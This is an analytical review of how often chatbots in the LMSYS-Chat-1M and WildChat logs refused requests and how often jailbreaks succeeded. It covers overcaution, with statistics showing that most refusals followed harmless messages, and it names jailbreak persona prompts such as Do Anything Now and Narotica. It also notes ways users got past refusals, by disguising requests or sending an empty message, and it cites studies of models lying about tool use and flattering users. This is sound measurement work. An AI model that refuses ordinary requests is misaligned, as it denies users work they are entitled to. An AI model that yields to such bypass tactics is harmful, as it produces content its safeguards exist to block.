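Most refusals in LMSYS-Chat-1M seem to have followed messages that were not risky by this measure. If Llama-2-13B-chat refused opening messages at its overall rate of 21.8%, it refused about 4,970 of them. Only 1,608 of those were risky, and the other two thirds had scores close to zero. By the same calculation, the share of refusals that followed messages that were not risky was between 58% and 74% for the other LMSYS models with an overall rate. These shares are approximate because the overall rates include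 replies later in the conversation.

Some of these refusals were probably cases where the chatbot said it was unable to do something, which Kireyev's definition counts as refusals. Others may have followed requests about hacking or drugs, which the filter had no category for, and some may have been overcautious. A refusal is weak evidence that the user asked for something harmful.

The judge found refusals in 24.3% of the base version of Llama-13B's replies to risky messages, the same share as for Vicuna-13B. This is odd, because the base model had only its initial training on large amounts of text and was never taught to refuse. A base model continues a text and often doesn't answer the question, so the judge may have mistaken some irrelevant replies for refusals. Labels from WildGuard, the study's second judge, would raise the figure to 39.1%.

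The two judges agreed 89% of the time overall but could differ widely on a single model. For GPT-4o-mini, WildGuard classed as compliance 82% of the responses that the main labels counted as refusals. Using WildGuard alone would lower the model's refusal rate on risky messages from 13.3% to 4.6%. Kireyev suggests that GPT-4o-mini often gave soft refusals, which decline one thing and offer another. The choice of judge mattered much less for a November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, which refused 16.3% of risky messages by the main labels and 16.9% by WildGuard's.

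### Samples made up only of risky messages

Kireyev also drew seven WildChat samples that contain only conversations with a risky opening message, because refusals are more common there. Refusals make up 4.1% to 16.3% of all labelled replies in these samples, but these figures don't describe ordinary traffic. For GPT-4.1-mini, refusals are 14.1% of labelled replies in the risky-only sample and 1.9% in the general one.

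Refusal rates for risky messages differ even between samples from the same site and the same version of a model. GPT-4.1-mini refused 1.8% of the risky opening messages in the general sample and 14.5% in the risky-only sample. GPT-4o-mini refused more often in the general sample, at 13.3%, than in the risky-only sample, at 4.0%.

A few heavy users may explain part of this. GPT-4.1-mini's risky-only sample has 20,690 conversations from 1,017 IP addresses, and 96% of the conversations came from addresses that appear more than once.

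The risky-only samples are more useful for comparing versions of GPT-4, although different people used each version. The March 2023 version refused 4.1% of risky opening messages, the November 2023 version refused 16.3%, and the January 2024 version refused 9.3%. Among messages with very high scores (at least 0.571), the rates were 11%, 42% and 26%, respectively. OpenAI seems to have made the model much stricter during 2023 and then relaxed it somewhat.

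GPT-3.5-Turbo's June 2023 version refused 8.7% of risky messages, about twice the rate of the March version of GPT-4. The pause in WildChat's GPT-4 service may therefore explain part of the mid-2023 drop in flagged replies, though the comparison is rough because the two samples cover different periods and users.

The November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo refused 8.4% of its sampled messages that month and 25.4% in March 2024. The model did not change between those months, so the most likely explanation is that people were sending it different requests.

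### When the same prompt got both responses

Chatbot output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. Ten WildChat conversations with GPT-4-Turbo began with the same request for a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotises another. Kireyev found that the model refused nine times and wrote the story once.

A single logged reply doesn't show whether a model will always refuse a request. If the model refuses each attempt independently with probability 0.9, a user who tries five times has a 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41% chance of getting at least one answer. The refusal rate across all replies would still be about 90%.

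Chance is a good explanation for why chatbots in WildChat refused a prompt in some conversations and answered it in others, because each of Kireyev's WildChat samples comes almost entirely from one model version, and at least 99.6% of conversations use the same randomness setting. The explanation is less clear for LMSYS-Chat-1M, where visitors could change the randomness setting and conversations labelled Vicuna-13B come from several versions of the model. If one version refused a prompt and another answered it, the difference between versions may be the reason.

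### What refusals did to the conversation

Kireyev used this randomness to estimate how refusals affect whether users write again. Comparing refused and answered users directly would be misleading because they tend to send different messages, and people who send risky messages are often less likely to continue whatever the reply. With Koala-13B, for example, the share of users who wrote again was 21 percentage points lower after a refusal than after an answer, but adjusting for what users had asked cut the gap to about 3 points.

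The adjustment uses the content of the opening message and its moderation score. From these, one statistical model predicts m, the chance that the user would write again after an answer. Another predicts e, the chance of a refusal. If Y is 1 when the user writes again and 0 otherwise, the estimated effect is

effect = [sum over refused conversations of (Y − m) − sum over answered conversations of (e / (1 − e)) × (Y − m)] ÷ number of refused conversations.

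The first sum compares what users did after a refusal with what they would probably have done after an answer. In one of the nine refused cartoon conversations, m was 0.293 and the user didn't write again, so the conversation contributes −0.293. The second sum corrects for errors in the predictions and gives more weight to answered messages that closely resemble refused ones.

Thirteen samples had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate, and seven of them showed a clear drop.

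| Model and sample | Change in the share of users who wrote again, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version, risky only | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 version, risky only | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 version, risky only | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
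| Vicuna-13B | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, risky only | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |

The other six models showed no clear effect. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the only sizeable positive estimate, at +8.2 points, but its range was −5.9 to +22.2. Kireyev attributes the result to users who kept retrying after a refusal.

These estimates assume that nothing other than the message's content and moderation score affected both the refusal and the user's next step. Some also depend on which judge's labels are used. With WildGuard's labels alone, the effect for Vicuna-13B shrinks to −1.8 points and could easily be zero, but the effects for the three GPT-4 versions remain clearly negative.

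Users who wrote again after a refusal weren't necessarily satisfied, since most of them repeated the request or tried to get round the refusal. The votes in Pasch's study come closer to measuring satisfaction. Safety refusals won 8% of their comparisons, statements of inability 16% and ordinary answers 36%. These percentages aren't adjusted for what people asked, so differences in the requests could explain part of the gap.

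Answers with a safety or ethical warning won 38% of the time, slightly more often than ordinary answers. Voters evidently didn't treat these answers as refusals, so researchers have good reason to keep the two categories separate.

When refusals make people leave, they can lower the measured refusal rate. A user who gives up after one refusal adds one reply to the dataset, while a user who gets answers may add ten. The share of replies that are refusals can then be much lower than the share of users whose first request the chatbot refused.

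### Old prompts, new models

The refusal rates in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat reflect how chatbots replied at the time. Researchers can also send the old prompts to a newer model and count its refusals. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from Beam's developer Reflection, did this with 100,000 prompts from filtered WildChat data. Beam refused 2.3%, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%.

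With that many prompts, the margin of error is about 0.1 percentage points if the prompts are independent, but WildChat's repeated templates could make the real uncertainty larger.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the 4.2% for GPT-4o in WildChat's general traffic, because filtering had already removed about a third of the conversations, including many that a model would probably refuse. The replay mostly tests whether models refuse ordinary requests that they should answer. Some of the refusals may still be justified, because filtering doesn't remove every harmful request.

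The refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. On the developer's safety tests, Beam didn't fully comply with 18.5% of harmless requests, about eight times its refusal rate in the replay. Counting changes of subject as non-compliance may explain part of the gap, but the harmless requests in such tests are also often written to resemble harmful ones.

*The LLM Has Left The Chat* tested how three open models responded to every user message in ShareGPT and a quarter of WildChat, with the original chatbot's earlier replies left in place. The models could also end the conversation, and a classifier checked separately for refusals. Depending on the model and method, the models ended 0% to 13% of conversations without refusing. This range can't be converted into a refusal rate because it excludes conversations in which the model refused.

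The old replies can also affect the new model. On a separate set of test prompts, GPT-4 mostly gave the same one-sentence refusal, and other models often ended the conversation when that sentence was in the transcript. In general, models were more likely to end a conversation when GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written the earlier reply. The researchers estimate that this could have inflated their rates for real conversations by up to four times. Refusals could be affected similarly, so replaying later turns may partly reflect the original chatbot's behavior.

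Replaying only opening messages avoids this problem, but the old transcripts don't show how users would have responded to the new model. If it refused a request, the user might have rephrased it or given up.

### ShareGPT copies without refusals

Vicuna had few safeguards but refused often, probably in part because its training on ShareGPT taught it to imitate ChatGPT's refusals along with its answers. Some developers who wanted models that refused less made "unfiltered" copies of ShareGPT by deleting material that contained stock refusal phrases.

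Dataset copies filtered with a list of refusal phrases can't provide a refusal rate. Suppose 8,000 of 100,000 conversations contain a refusal. The filter removes 6,000 of them, along with 4,000 conversations that contain only an apology or a warning. The filtered copy then has 2,000 refusals in 90,000 conversations, or 2.2% instead of the original 8%. The lower figure mainly reflects how many refusals the phrase list missed.

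Counting the deleted conversations doesn't solve the problem, because in this example it would give a rate of 10% when the true rate is 8%. To find the true rate, a researcher would need a copy of the dataset from before the deletions.

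## How often harmful requests were answered

The papers that introduced WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M report how often jailbreaks succeeded. Both count a jailbreak as successful if a filter flagged the chatbot's reply. By this measure, success rates range from 6% for one cautious model to 95% for a model with few safeguards. Both figures are for chatbots from 2023.

### Why an unflagged reply is not always a refusal

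An unflagged reply may be a refusal, a harmless answer, or a harmful answer that the filter missed. Zheng and colleagues count a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if it contains a flagged user message. On the LMSYS site, GPT-4 gave no flagged reply in about 70% of these conversations, but Kireyev found that it refused only 30% of risky opening messages there. Kireyev's sample includes much milder messages, which probably explains part of the difference, but some of the unflagged replies were probably answers rather than refusals.

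Newer studies often label refusal and harm separately. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) does this with WildGuard and points out that a model can fail to comply without refusing. It may misunderstand the request or write something useless.

Two invented conversations show how a flag can mislead in either direction.

In one example, a user receives threatening messages in a foreign language and asks for a translation to show the police. The filter flags both the user's message and the reply because both contain the threats. Zheng and colleagues would count this as a successful jailbreak, although the user wasn't trying to get around the model's safeguards and the reply was harmless.

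In the other, a user pastes in a well-known persona prompt and asks for an email that poses as a bank and collects passwords. The chatbot writes the email in polite, businesslike language. The 2023 version of OpenAI's filter had no category for fraud, and the reply contains no rude language for Detoxify to detect, so neither is likely to flag it. Zhao and colleagues would record a failed jailbreak, and Zheng and colleagues would record an attempt only if the filter flagged the persona prompt.

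Even a perfectly accurate label for harmful content wouldn't show how dangerous a reply was. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of how researchers measure attack success, cautions that evaluators score whether a reply meets a stated criterion, not how much it could help someone do harm. An explicit story and a working poison recipe can each count as one success.

### Seven known prompts in WildChat

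Zhao and colleagues calculated a success rate for each of the seven jailbreak prompts they traced in WildChat. They counted an attempt as successful if either Detoxify, with its low cut-off of 0.1, or OpenAI's filter flagged the reply.

| Prompt | Occurrences | Users (IP addresses) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 71.16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 68.34% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 65.91% |
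| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 61.82% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 60.78% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 38.42% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 15.83% |

The overall rate, weighted by occurrences, is about 52%. The order of the top five means little, because many occurrences come from the same people. If each user counts as one observation, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points for JailMommy but only about 3 for Do Anything Now, so chance can't explain the low rate for Do Anything Now.

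It is tempting to conclude that chatbots had learned to resist Do Anything Now, the most widely used of the seven. That may be partly true, but the rate depends on three things. If mistaken flags are ignored,

success rate = share of prompts answered × share of answers that are harmful × share of harmful answers flagged.

Suppose the chatbot went along with the prompt 80% of the time, 40% of those answers were harmful, and the filters caught half of the harmful ones. The success rate would be 16%. It would also be 16% if the chatbot went along only 20% of the time, all of those answers were harmful, and the filters caught 20% of them. Two prompts can therefore have the same success rate even if the chatbot goes along with one four times as often as the other.

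Do Anything Now is a general persona prompt, so users could follow it with a harmless question or with one about hacking or drugs, which the filters weren't designed to detect. Its rate of toxic output is still more than twice the 6.58% of all WildChat replies that at least one filter flagged.

The prompts for erotica are different because they specify the content. Narotica, the only one Zhao and colleagues print in full, tells the chatbot to write sexually explicit fiction. Nearly any story that follows its instructions will contain wording that the filters easily detect. A high success rate for such a prompt therefore reflects both how often the chatbot complied and how well the filters detect sexual text.

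Even for Narotica, the 38% of replies without a flag may not all have been refusals. The prompt ends with a space for the user's own scenario. If the user left it blank, the chatbot may have agreed and asked for one, and the explicit text would have come in a later reply, which this count doesn't include.

The prompts may also have been popular at different times or with different models. The share of flagged replies fell sharply after June 2023, so a prompt used mostly before then would look more effective than one used mostly afterwards. Success rates by month and model would show how much this matters.

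The rates also understate how often persistent users got what they wanted. Users of Do Anything Now sent it 4.4 times each on average. If each try had an independent 15.83% chance of success, someone who sent it four times would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one flagged reply. Kireyev also found that some users got past a refusal by sending an empty message, and the success rates would not count the reply that followed.

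### Success per attempt in LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zheng and colleagues give the number of attempts and successes for seven models. A conversation counts as a success if the filter flagged any of the model's replies. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt | Sexual share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 7,083 | 6,721 | 95% | 93% |
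| Vicuna-13B | 15,925 | 13,463 | 85% | 81% |
| Alpaca-13B | 3,043 | 2,112 | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 175 | 94 | 54% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 368 | 109 | 30% | 71% |
| Claude-2 | 78 | 18 | 23% | 67% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 831 | 53 | 6% | 34% |

The success rate for all seven models together is 82%, but the two versions of Vicuna account for 89% of the successes, so the combined rate is a poor measure of how the commercial chatbots performed. The rate for Claude-2 is based on only 78 attempts, and its margin of error of about 9 percentage points is too large to show whether Claude-2 resisted better than GPT-4.

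The shares of sexual content assume that the paper's category counts describe successes, not attempts. This seems right, because the counts for Llama-2-13B-chat total only 46, compared with 831 attempts. For every other model, most successes involved sexual content, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models helped with violence and no evidence of how often they helped with fraud or malware.

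Measuring success over whole conversations makes an attempt more likely to count as successful, because the flagged reply need not answer the flagged message and could even come before it. A long conversation also gives the model more chances to produce a flagged reply.

A single conversation can also contain both a refusal and a success. Zheng and colleagues quote one in which GPT-4 refused a request for a sexual story, then answered after the user disguised the request. A count of conversations would record the success but not the refusal.

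The percentages may also be too high because the definition of a success doesn't require a flagged user message, which means some successes may not be attempts. In the small LMSYS sample that Zhao and colleagues checked, the filter flagged 4.12% of replies but only 3.08% of user messages. So at least a quarter of the flagged replies must have followed an unflagged message, though some of those messages may have been short follow-ups, such as "continue", in a conversation that already had a flag.

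Some successful jailbreaks are quite mild. In another conversation that Zheng and colleagues present as a jailbreak of GPT-4, the user asks for increasingly bold versions of a seduction story, and the quoted replies are suggestive but not graphic. Whether this is a safety failure depends on the policy, but it is clearly less serious than giving instructions for hurting somebody.

### The same 50 conversations on six models

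The success rates above aren't a fair way to rank the models, because people sent different requests to different models. In a more controlled test, Zheng and colleagues took the top five jailbreak attempts from each of ten models and gave all 50 to six models. They counted a jailbreak as successful if the August 2023 version of OpenAI's filter flagged the model's response.

| Model | Successes out of 50 | Success rate in the test | Successes per attempt in the logs |
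|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B | 37 | 74% | 69% |
| Vicuna-13B | 33 | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 17 | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 17 | 34% | 54% |
| Claude-2 | 9 | 18% | 23% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 8 | 16% | 6% |

The test results broadly match the logs. The two open models without safety training did much worse than the others, while Llama-2-13B-chat and Claude-2 did best. But GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 tied in the test, although GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate in the logs was 24 points higher than GPT-4's. With 50 conversations, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 19 points, so the test could have missed a moderate gap. A 24-point gap is unlikely, which suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo's higher rate in the logs was partly due to what its users asked for.

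Llama-2-13B-chat failed more often in the test than in the logs, perhaps because the top attempts were harder to resist than the average flagged message. Many flagged messages involved no trick. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers ranked the attempts, but they evidently didn't choose them at random. The 16% is therefore not an estimate of how often the model gave in to ordinary harmful requests.

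The Vicuna-13B test used version 1.5, while the logged conversations came from earlier versions, according to Kireyev. Some of the drop from 85% to 66% could reflect the change in version.

The test removes differences in what users asked for, but it still relies on the filter, so a model that answers in restrained language will look safer than one that answers the same request crudely.

### A lower rate from pooled datasets

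In a 2025 analysis of six datasets, Creo and colleagues found that 36,288 of the 110,229 conversations with a toxic user message (33%) also had a toxic reply. This success rate is far below the 82% for the seven LMSYS models, although 45% of the conversations Creo and colleagues analyzed came from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

One reason is that the pooled data includes many conversations with ChatGPT, which had stronger safeguards than Vicuna. Another is that Creo and colleagues used Detoxify for most of the other datasets, and Detoxify flags replies less readily than user messages. On WildChat, with the lower cut-off of 0.1, it flagged 8.12% of user messages and 3.91% of replies, so the success rate per message could not exceed 48% even if every flagged reply followed a flagged message. The same calculation for OpenAI's filter gives a maximum of 86%. The apparent success rate can therefore differ greatly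 between filters, even for the same replies.

The denominator also includes people who simply insulted the chatbot, which lowers the success rate even though there was no harmful request to answer.

### Newer models on old prompts

More recent studies have tested newer models on unsafe WildChat prompts. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested open models from 2024 and early 2025 on 370 prompts. *UpSafe°C* (2025) follows the same set-up and describes its WildChat prompts as a random sample of toxic English conversations.

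Wang and colleagues judged the replies with Llama Guard because earlier research had found it more accurate than OpenAI's filter or a search for refusal phrases. The table gives the share of unsafe replies, calculated from the paper's safety rates. It also includes StrongReject, a set of 313 instructions that violate common policies. The "distilled" versions are models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

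| Model | Unsafe replies, WildChat | Unsafe replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety-trained | 23.2% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, distilled | 47.3% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety-trained | 24.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, distilled | 41.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety-trained | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 31.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, safety-trained | 14.9% | 1.0% |
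| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 22.4% | 31.6% |

The safety-trained models gave unsafe replies much more often on WildChat than on StrongReject, while the distilled models gave them more often on StrongReject. This is probably because the two sets contain different kinds of requests. StrongReject's requests are plainly forbidden, so safety training covers them well. Toxic WildChat conversations often involve explicit fiction, which a model may write even if it refuses to explain how to commit a crime.

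Some of the WildChat prompts may also be harmless. If the sample used WildChat's label for whole conversations, it could include harmless prompts from conversations where only a reply was flagged, which would lower every model's rate.

These models are small and outdated. OpenAI has tested newer ones on WildChat, but for a different purpose. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) sampled about 100,000 conversations and had five models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write a new final reply to each. An LLM judge then checked the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, including sexual content, violent wrongdoing and biological risk. The others include inventing facts and lying about tool use.

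For the three newest models, the rates in WildChat predicted those in OpenAI's private ChatGPT traffic to within a factor of about three on average. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper on the method, also concludes that public chat data can give useful estimates of how often models misbehave in real use. This is good evidence that old WildChat prompts remain useful for testing new chatbots, though the predictions were much worse for behaviour involving tools and long tasks.

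However, these rates are shares of all conversations, not of harmful requests. Suppose 1 in 1,000 replies contains disallowed content. If 60 of the 1,000 replies were to requests for such content, the model answered 1.7% of harmful requests. If five were, it answered 20%. Sheahan and Carroll focus on how well the rates match and don't report the share of harmful requests that were answered.

They also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, but asked the judge to look for any misaligned behaviour, so the scores mix harmful answers with other faults. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models released as recently as September 2026 on messages based on WildChat, but looked for flattery, false intimacy and similar behaviour. There seems to be no published figure for how often the leading models of late 2026 answer the harmful requests in WildChat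 or LMSYS-Chat-1M.
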